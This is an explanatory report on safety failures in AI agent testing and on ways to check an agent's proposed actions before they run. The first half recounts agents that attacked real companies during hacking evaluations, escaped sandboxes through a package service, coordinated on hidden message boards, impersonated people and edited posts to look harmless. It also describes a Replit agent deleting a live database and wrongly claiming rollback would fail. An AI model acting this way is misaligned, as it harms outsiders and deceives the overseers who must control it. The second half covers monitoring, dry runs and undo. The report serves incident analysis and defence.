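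In four of the six runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted passwords and similar credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks whether an invented name is already in use, but the real domain was not widely known and the check missed it. The instructions also gave the target's internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation, but Anthropic's prompt did not limit where Claude could look.

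In another run, Claude published a malicious software package on a public site, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an unreleased Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

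The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so they went unnoticed for up to three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

A similar mistake affected a test of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, as reported by the software vendor Hexnode, a configuration error at Irregular left the internet accessible to the model, which attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, dates the incident to 29 July. Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own three incidents on 27 July. If CyberScoop's date is right, at least one connection was still open two days after that warning.

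Before testing an agent, testers should check the boundary between the test and the outside world. From each machine the agent can use, they should try to reach an outside computer that they control, and the attempt should fail. They should repeat the check whenever anyone changes the network. If the test includes an invented company, its web address should be one that nobody can register. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".example" for this purpose, and using one is more dependable than checking whether a name is already taken.

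The false instruction also did harm, because telling an agent that it is offline gives it a reason to discount evidence that it is online. In the package run, the model reasoned early on that publishing would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet, but then concluded that everything around it was simulated. As with the non-hazardous label on the Apollo 1 rehearsal, nobody had checked whether the instruction matched the actual conditions.

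### Internet access on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and the testers wanted conditions like those of a human attacker. The institute ran seven models 122 times on two practice networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's files opened them in an isolated environment, where they could do no damage. AISI found no real-world harm,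 but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people staying alert.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate would plausibly lie between about 4 and 14 per cent. But they were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, so the real uncertainty is greater. The rate also differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 in which AISI used it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one out of 35, and the other five models accounted for none out of 44.

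AISI needed limits on how agents could use their internet connection, which was working as planned, so checking for leaks would not have helped. One such limit is to allow access only to an approved list of sites. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of providing it by default.

Permission to read a website can be riskier than it looks. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers who found the posts believe the agents had permission only to read the internet but found a way to write to it. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. It is unclear whether this happened in training or in a test, so the case is only loosely comparable to the others.

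Trajectory Labs also began by deliberately giving its agents access. They could use Epoch AI's website to look for the official answers to ten mathematics problems, according to *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The problems did not exist. *Niewinny asystent?*, on the Polish news site Geekweek, reports that the instructions repeatedly told the agents never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the live website for administrators' credentials and restricted records.

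Epoch AI noticed and set up an "agent hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some impersonating Epoch AI employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy the staff had set up. In effect, the test tried out the behaviour it was meant to detect on a real organisation that had not agreed to take part.

### Agents that broke out

OpenAI had not given its agents internet access, but they could use an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent made the service send a request to the internet. Other agents learned the method from notes left in the service, which became an unauthorised message board.

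An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who later responded to the problem did not know how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Engineers closed a known security hole and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had restored both the board and their internet access.

Their task was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have no known solution. Agents that were stuck began searching other companies' systems for answers. They took control of a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, but found nothing useful there. Between 10 and 13 July they used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained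 some private data and collected credentials for other systems.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes an attack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on their message board. Much of the effort had no effect on their scores. Many agents already had the answer they needed but had read that the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

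Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. Willison, a software developer, recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it had already done so.

Trajectory Labs had a smaller breakout after its first test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) that the company told Epoch AI the next morning that its agents were responsible, and the two agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy, looked up the real site's address and went back to it. The testers blocked that address, so the agents used another. When the testers blocked all direct connections, one agent read the site through an outside service that fetches web pages.

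Each of those blocks stopped only the route that the agents had just used. A safer sandbox has no outside connection and contains a fixed copy of whatever software the agents need. OpenAI's package service was a reasonable attempt to give agents tools without internet access, but the service was itself connected to the internet, so a flaw in it gave agents a way out. Separate tests should share such a service only if agents in one test cannot leave anything there for agents in another.

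The number of runs also matters. If each run has an independent chance q of doing harm outside, the chance that at least one of N runs does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a programme of 23,500 runs would have a 63 per cent chance of harming someone. A boundary that almost never fails in a single run can therefore be inadequate for a whole programme. If agents can share what they find, one agent's way through the boundary may work for all of them, and the harm could then be greater than this calculation implies.

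### Were these set-up errors?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test, and alignment is how well a model's conduct matches what people want from it. Anthropic has a good case as far as how the incidents began, because it told Claude in the prompt to break into something and wrongly assured it that nothing real was within reach. A person in a training exercise might well have made the same mistake.

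Other evidence supports this view. AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), acknowledges that nobody told the agents what they must not do online, and that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. AISI also set up some runs wrongly, so the task appeared to have no legitimate solution. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure on the same problems. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

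The set-up explains much less of what the agents did once there were signs that their targets were real. In all four runs against the company with the unlucky name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it continued each time. The unreleased Claude model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though later than Anthropic would have liked. That could mean newer models behave better, but the scenarios differed and there were only a handful of runs, and Anthropic treats the comparison with caution.

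At AISI, no prompt claimed that the internet was unavailable, and agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. At OpenAI, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", considered the goal, and went along with the group. Others read the same message board and refused to take part, so the set-up alone cannot explain either response.

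How to judge the agents' attacks depends heavily on whether they thought their surroundings were real, and AISI found mixed evidence on this. An agent with good reason to think a target is part of the exercise is only carrying out its assignment when it attacks. But a sincere mistake can also reveal a dangerous weakness. In the package run, Claude took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. An agent that mistakes a real environment for a staged one on such thin evidence could do the same while working for a customer.

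If OpenAI's safeguards reduce the rate of attacks a hundredfold, a hundred times as many similar tasks would still produce as many attacks as before. Ordinary customers rarely ask for the impossible, which lowers the risk, but they run far more tasks than testers do. The agents that attacked Epoch AI had Google's usual safeguards switched on, but their instructions were exceptionally insistent. Epoch AI has not independently confirmed which model the agents used.

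It makes sense to record the agents' conduct as a test result, even where a tester's mistake gave them the opportunity. Opus 4.7's persistence is useful information about the model, whoever left the connection open. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about its own incident, judging it a failure of alignment as much as of security. One of the outside investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". The term "set-up error" fits Anthropic's open connection, but it doesn't adequately describe an agent inventing people to deceive a volunteer programmer.

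### What the testers changed

The organisations first responded by halting tests or training. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the company also temporarily halted training and reorganised. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its alert and cut off internal access to its most capable models. OpenAI paused part of its training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that type was still on hold in late August. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November.

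OpenAI then required stronger isolation, so that compromising a single program or supporting service would no longer be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also requires automatic monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had such monitors before the attack but was not using them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

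AISI is also introducing live monitoring that can block an action. Its security team caught the July incident three days after the behaviour began, when general checks on network traffic showed an agent using an anonymity network. The behaviour might have gone on for longer if the agent had stayed on ordinary connections.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The company now has clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default, but at the rate recorded by Epoch AI's decoy, about 200 requests a minute, a group of agents could make another 6,000 requests before anyone had to intervene. OpenAI says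 it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down a run automatically.

Some outsiders learned of the danger sooner than others. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday, though by 30 July it had still not reached one of them. Trajectory Labs took until the next morning to give its warning. A weekend is a long delay for a company whose passwords have leaked. Planners can avoid it by deciding before the test who will warn outsiders, setting a deadline of hours, and preparing contacts at the companies that host most websites and software. Testers should send the warning as soon as they suspect a problem, because the recipient can check its own records while they are still checking theirs.

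OpenAI's agreements with outside testers are also changing. CyberScoop reports that the company will review the testers' requests for internet access and their conditions for stopping a test. Anthropic and AISI have both approached METR about independent reviews. METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

Independent reviews are valuable because companies have an interest in how the public understands their accidents, but their value depends on what they cover. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The version of their report published by Redwood Research covers 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the warnings in May and the week in which agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports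 that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the proposed remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

### The cost of testing less

These incidents could lead developers to test less, or regulators to make testing harder. Less testing would protect outsiders from the tests but not from the models. Without the AISI runs, nobody would know that Mythos 5 could behave this way with its filters off. People might have learned it later from an agent with wider access and no security team watching it.

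The decision rule counts damage to outsiders as part of E, the loss if a flaw appears during the test. Isolating a test reduces E but may make it miss some dangerous abilities. If a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 in service, 20 in an online test and 1 in an isolated test, then by the comparison used earlier for safer tests, the isolated test is better as long as it finds at least 81 per cent as many dangers as the online one. If the loss in service were 10,000, it would have to find 99.8 per cent as many. This higher threshold is the best argument for keeping tests realistic, and it applies to the models that worry people most.

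But a realistic test seldom needs to involve outsiders. AISI's agents needed the internet mainly for tools, and testers could put a fixed copy of those inside the sandbox. Practice networks can include imitation websites and simulated employees for agents to deceive. An imitation will miss something, and agents may recognise it as fake, as they did with the copy of Epoch AI's site. A tester who still needs the live internet can run the isolated test first and go online only for the questions it leaves open, with an approved list of sites and someone watching.

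Testers can also remove hazards that contribute little to the result. In OpenAI's incident, 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board came from the 198 that its models had never solved. Those were 22 per cent of the set, so an unsolved problem was more than 40 times as likely to appear there as one they had solved. The unsolved problems should stay in the test, because the first correct answer to one of them would reveal a new ability, but the tester can limit how long an agent works on each problem and let it report that it is stuck without losing credit. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and AISI is adding checks that its tasks have a legitimate solution.

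## Testing an action that an AI system proposes

The agents in those evaluations attacked their targets without asking anyone. In ordinary use, many agents propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. That person has to judge the action before it runs, though its faults may appear only afterward. Suppose an agent asks to delete 100,000 customer records that it has identified as duplicates, using a one-line command that looks correct. If some of the records are not duplicates, the reviewer may not find out until customers complain. Running the command to test it would delete those records too.

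### The Replit database

In July 2025 an AI agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Lemkin was building software with the agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. He had already declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it.

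After deleting a live production database, Replit's AI coding tool told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the loss permanent, but Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked after all. A few days later, according to the blogger Vanlightly, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

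Lemkin had asked to review changes, but the review depended entirely on the agent following that instruction. Replit's remedies were better because they worked even if the agent ignored instructions. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and worked on a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. A reviewer can get the same protection by giving the agent an account that can only read live data and having a separate program run the commands a person has approved.

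The agent also wrongly said that a rollback would not work. That mistake could have led Lemkin to lose his data only if he had believed it. But an agent that wrongly said a rollback would work could persuade a reviewer to approve an irreversible action.

### From a dry run to full execution

A reviewer can try out a proposed action in several ways. The table lists them in order of how much they expose to harm.

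| Option | How it works | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Software lists the changes without making them | Wrong targets and surprising totals | Effects that the software does not list |
| Emulated tools | A program or language model imitates the real system | Risky plans | Anything the imitation gets wrong |
| Copy of the system | The action runs on duplicate data | Errors and broken links between records | Faults that depend on real users or outside systems |
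| Live trial on a small part | The action runs on, say, 1 per cent of the records | Faults that appear only in the real system | Rare, slow or large-scale faults |
| Full execution | The action runs on everything | Any fault that someone notices | The chance to prevent the loss |

A **dry run** reports what an action would do without doing it. For the deletion, the reviewer can use the agent's selection rule to search for records instead of deleting them. If the agent expected 100,000 records and the search returns 900,000, the reviewer has found a serious fault in a few seconds. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that AWS and Kubernetes, two widely used systems for running software, already offer dry runs. It suggests that other services should also let people preview the results of an agent's action before making them final.

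Reading a random sample of the listed records helps, but a sample without mistakes doesn't rule out a low error rate, just as the tests without a fire before Apollo 1 didn't rule out a later fire. Finding no mistakes in 300 records rules out only error rates above about 1 per cent, and an error rate of 1 per cent could still mean deleting the records of 1,000 real customers.

A dry run must also be harmless itself. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) warns that a database command beginning with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can call functions that do more than read. Using a database account that has no permission to change anything is a better safeguard than relying on the command's wording. Even then, the dry run's list may leave out effects in other systems, such as a billing program that closes a customer's account when the customer's record is deleted.

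### Emulated tools and predicted consequences

Emulation replaces the real system with an imitation. In an early example, ToolEmu (2023), Ruan and colleagues used a language model to imitate agents' tools and look for risky behaviour without connecting the agents to real systems. This kind of testing takes few resources and shows what an agent tends to do. But to judge a particular action, a reviewer needs the imitation to reproduce that action's consequences accurately.

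*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict what an action will do to a system. Seven models received the full state of a system, an action, and the program code that would carry it out, and had to predict the system's reply and its new state. When the action changed nothing, they got the state right at least 99 per cent of the time. In the 300 cases where the action changed something, they got it right only 10 to 23 per cent of the time.

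Many of the errors would have been hard to notice, because a tester who read only the replies would have seen a successful action. When a case had at least three changes and the model got the state wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50 to 64 per cent of the time.

These scores somewhat understate the models' ability. Liu and colleagues required an exact match, so a model failed if it could not guess a time set by the system's clock. The main results also come from models running without extended reasoning. Actions that change many items in the same way, such as bulk deletions, were among the easier ones. But the models often overlooked side effects in other parts of the system, which a reviewer most needs to know about after a dry run.

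Simulations improve when their makers study the real system. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with real ones from Lark, an office application. It found that tools simulated from documentation alone returned generic errors where the real ones returned specific codes. Basing the simulation on observed behaviour made its replies roughly three times as similar to the real ones. Users are also hard to simulate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulated ones and found that the simulated users made agents look more successful than they were.

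A related method asks a model to predict the consequences of each action and blocks actions that look dangerous. *SafePred* (2026) argues that such forecasts help most with long-term risks, which a check on the current step alone would miss. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks, with and without a required forecast before each action.

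On the digital tasks, the forecasts raised all four models' safety scores by about 3 to 10 points out of 100. Three models completed less of their work, and the average task used more than six times as much text. On the household tasks, only one of the four models completed more tasks safely. In a separate experiment, longer-range forecasts tended to miss more risks, which weakens the argument that forecasts help most with long-term dangers.

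Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecasts for one model with irrelevant text. Its safety score was 3.5 points higher than with real forecasts, but its task completion was 10.5 points lower. When they reversed the forecasts, the safety score reached 90 and task completion fell to 14. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a better safety score does not show that the forecasts were good. A reviewer can reasonably treat a predicted danger as a reason to look closer, but should not treat a prediction of no danger as a reason to approve an action.

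### Running the action on a copy

Instead of predicting what a command will do, the reviewer can run it in the real software on a copy of the data. For the deletion, the reviewer can restore last night's backup to a separate server, run the command there, and check whether customers can still log in and invoices still match. Restoring the backup also shows whether it works, which matters if the real deletion goes wrong.

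The loss E is zero only if the copy cannot reach anything real. A test on a copied customer database could send 100,000 farewell messages if the copy is still connected to the email service. The internet connections left open in the 2026 hacking evaluations were the same kind of failure.

Copies also differ from the original in that they may be a day old, have no users, and lack connections to other companies' systems. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, notes that a task can run successfully in a simulator whose behaviour differs from the real system's. As with any safer test, the reviewer should check which faults the copy can reproduce. A copy will show whether the deletion removes the wrong records or leaves invoices without a customer. It will not show whether the deletion would overload the live server if the copy is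 smaller than the original, or whether a partner company's database would automatically repeat the deletion if the copy is not connected to it.

A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, as some agents did with the copy of Epoch AI's website. If the action is a fixed script, the reviewer can test that exact script and then run it without letting the agent rewrite it.

Testing each action on a copy can still miss a danger that comes from several actions together. Zhao and colleagues first tried each of an agent's proposed actions in an isolated copy. Violations still occurred later in the task, so the safety score of 84.7 was no better than the 85.1 the same model achieved with predictions.

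Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe an agent that investigates a breakdown, reads a log containing a password-like key, and posts a summary of the log to the company's chat. Each step is routine, but together they can leak the key. Their system, Cordon, makes local changes in a temporary copy and queues outgoing messages. It checks the whole task, including which information went into which message, before it makes the changes permanent or sends anything.

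On 45 tasks that led to a violation, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while an approach modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed both the system and the comparison, so an independent test might show a smaller advantage. If an agent needs a reply to a message that is being held back, it cannot finish the task until someone releases the message.

### A live trial on a small part

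Some faults appear only in the real system, so a reviewer may want to apply build-up to the data by deleting 1 per cent of the records, waiting, and then continuing in larger steps. The first 1,000 records should be a random sample. If the agent starts with the oldest ones, they may all be abandoned accounts, and deleting them might not reveal a fault that affects active users.

The trial can miss a rare fault. If one record in 500 is wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will include at least one wrong record 86 per cent of the time. If one in 5,000 is wrong, the chance is only 18 per cent, although the full deletion would remove the records of about 20 real customers. Somebody must also notice the mistake, and if customers log in about once a month, a one-day trial will probably end before the affected ones complain.

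Dividing an action into parts gives it more chances to fail halfway. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a common case, in which an action succeeds but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent cannot tell whether the action happened. The study ran 2,880 pairs of trials with two small language models, introducing the fault in one trial of each pair. The agents completed 84 per cent of the tasks without the fault. When it occurred, they completed only 47 per cent of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried repeated an action that had already taken effect in 53 per cent of trials.

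Larger commercial models showed a similar gap. The best remedy was to attach a unique number to each request, so that the receiving system could recognise and ignore repeats. This raised the success rate after a fault from 40 to 100 per cent on a subscription renewal task. It did not help where the receiving system ignored the numbers.

Naming the exact records to delete can provide similar protection. Repeating "delete the 1,000 oldest records" removes another 1,000, while repeating "delete the records with these 1,000 customer numbers" removes nothing more.

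### The bulk deletion in numbers

Suppose the proposed deletion has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and carrying it out with the flaw would cause a loss of 1,000. In the decision rule, p = 0.05 and L = 1,000. A test on an isolated copy would find the flaw four times out of five, so d = 0.8 and E = 0. Before costs, the test saves

0.05 × 0.8 × (1,000 − 0) = 40.

If the deletion passes, the chance of a flaw falls to

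(0.05 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.0104.

The reviewer could then run a live trial on 1 per cent of the records. If it would find nine in ten of the remaining flaws and lose 1 per cent of L when it did, then d = 0.9 and E = 10. It saves another

0.0104 × 0.9 × (1,000 − 10) = 9.3.

The table compares the possible plans before the reviewer has run any test.

| Plan | Expected loss, before the cost of testing |
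|---|---|
| Delete everything at once | 50 |
| Test on a copy, then delete everything | 10 |
| Live trial, then delete the rest | 5.5 |
| Test on a copy, then live trial, then delete the rest | 1.1 |

The live trial alone does better than the copy alone, because it finds more flaws and causes little loss when it finds one. If the live trial is going ahead anyway, using the copy as well is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 4.4.

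That conclusion depends on the damage staying within the 1 per cent. If the deletion could corrupt an index that all the records share, a trial on 1,000 records might lose 500 instead of 10. The expected loss would then be 27.5 with the live trial alone and 5.5 with a test on a copy first. Testing on a copy is therefore most valuable when nobody is sure that the live trial's damage will stay small. The live trial's detection rate of 90 per cent is probably optimistic too, since flaws that the copy missed may also be hard to find in a live trial.

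Publishing a secret is different, because nobody can do it partially or undo it. If an agent proposes to post a document that may contain a trade secret, showing the document to 1 per cent of the readers exposes any secret in it to people who can copy it. E equals L, so the trial saves nothing, as with felling the chimney. With the same values as in the copy test, a check before publication can still save 40. The reviewer can read the exact text, search it for known secrets and confirm who will receive it.

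### How far undo can replace testing

Patil and colleagues argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the command that produces it. They proposed letting the agent act, giving the user a way to undo the result, and limiting the agent's permissions where the result can't be undone. For example, a user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but not give it access to a bank account.

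Their system, also called GoEX, can use a language model to write a command, a second command that reverses it, and a small imitation database. It runs both commands on the imitation, checks whether the original state returns, and asks the user for final confirmation. Because the same model writes the command, the reversal and the test, all three may share an omission. For example, if deleting a customer also deletes their invoices, the model may leave invoices out of all three. For databases that support it, a more dependable option is to leave the change provisional until the user accepts or cancels it. Patil and colleagues described a design and reported no measurements of how often the reversal worked.

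Testing an action beforehand is less valuable if the action can be reliably undone. If a backup can recover 90 per cent of the loss from the bulk deletion, L falls from 1,000 to 100, and the test on a copy saves 4 instead of 40. But the lower value of L is justified only if someone has tried restoring the backup.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a sent message fails the last condition if someone has already read it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's memory of a conversation, which its operator can always roll back, from the outside world, where rollback is only partly possible.

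Even an exact restoration can erase later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent changed a file and someone else then edited it. Restoring the saved file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when both were on the same line. Similarly, in databases, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added to it. Replit's rollback also reverts the user's own edits along with the agent's, according to a description quoted by The Stack.

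People also disagree about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Of the 203 tools that had some effect, they provisionally labelled 115 irreversible. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, he agreed with the original label for only 75, and most of his other ratings were stricter. Part of the disagreement was over whether outsiders might see a change. Because such labels are open to interpretation, trying the undo on a copy is safer than relying on them.

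Few agents can undo their effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

### The cost of review

The usual objection to all this checking is that it takes away the advantage of having an agent, and there is good evidence for this. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that blocks an action unless it can find a sufficiently reliable way to reverse it. It scores the reversal by its weakest step, so one irreversible step is enough to block the action. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

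The average score for completing tasks rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. One small model improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on the airline tasks, while a stronger model fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on the shop tasks. The scores did not measure harm directly, so we cannot tell from them whether the blocked actions would have been harmful. But a rule against all irreversible actions will also stop an agent from doing many things customers have asked for.

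Asking a person each time takes up that person's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless tasks. A simple rule requiring approval before any change would have interrupted the agent 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per task. If each request took two minutes, a person would spend about three minutes per task. The greater danger is that someone who receives so many requests, nearly all of them harmless, will start approving them without reading them.

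Better rules can add protection without many more interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi also studied 29 runs in which an agent had carried out an attacker's hidden instructions. The simple rule would have required approval for the harmful action in 18 of them. A stricter rule, which also required approval before the agent contacted an unapproved outside address after reading data, would have done so in all 29, with only nine more interruptions across the harmless tasks. The stricter rule covers the other 11 runs only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that it would stop attacks in general.

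The decision rule can help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Suppose a check takes time worth 0.1 and finds four flaws in five. For an edit with a 5 per cent chance of a flaw and a loss of 1, the check reduces the expected loss by only 0.04, so it is not worth making. For the bulk deletion, it reduces the expected loss by 40. Reviewers can therefore let agents make small changes that they know how to undo, and concentrate on actions that affect many people, move money, change who has access, or release information. They should also watch for small actions that add up, since an agent that deletes one record at a time can eventually delete all 100,000.

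### When no safe test exists

For some actions, such as publishing a document or paying a stranger, the reviewer may find no safe test that answers the important question. More analysis is then often the best option, because it can find a flaw without causing harm. As with the safety arguments for particle colliders, a second check is most useful when it doesn't miss the same errors as the first. A second reviewer should therefore start from the original data instead of the agent's explanation, and a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

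The reviewer can also look for an action that achieves the same purpose and is easier to reverse. Instead of deleting the 100,000 records, the company could hide them for three months and then delete those that nobody has asked for. If restoring a wrongly hidden customer does a hundredth of the damage of losing one, L falls from 1,000 to 10, and the expected loss with no test falls from 50 to 0.5. If a document may contain a password, changing the password first makes publishing the document much less harmful. If an agent proposes to send an email, delaying it by an hour gives someone time to stop it.

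If no such alternative exists, the reviewer should compare the action's benefit with its expected loss, p·L. A deletion that has passed the test on a copy still has an expected loss of 10.4. If its only benefit is saving storage worth 5, and nobody can reduce the risk further, the reviewer should decline it. The planner described in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) follows a similar principle. It simulates each possible action, discards those that would break a safety condition, and defers if none remain. Deferring is a sensible default, but waiting can do harm. If the proposed action would close a security hole that attackers are already using, the reviewer has to count the loss from leaving it open.

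Sometimes the benefit is large enough to justify going ahead without a safe test. Whoever approves the action should record it as a decision to execute, along with their estimates of p and L, the questions that nobody could test, and the plan for warning the people affected if it goes wrong. Calling the action a trial would be misleading when the trial can do all the damage, and reviewers could check it less carefully as a result, much as they did when the Apollo 1 rehearsal was labeled non-hazardous. For example, a reviewer who would refuse a request to publish a document should also refuse a request to publish it as a test.
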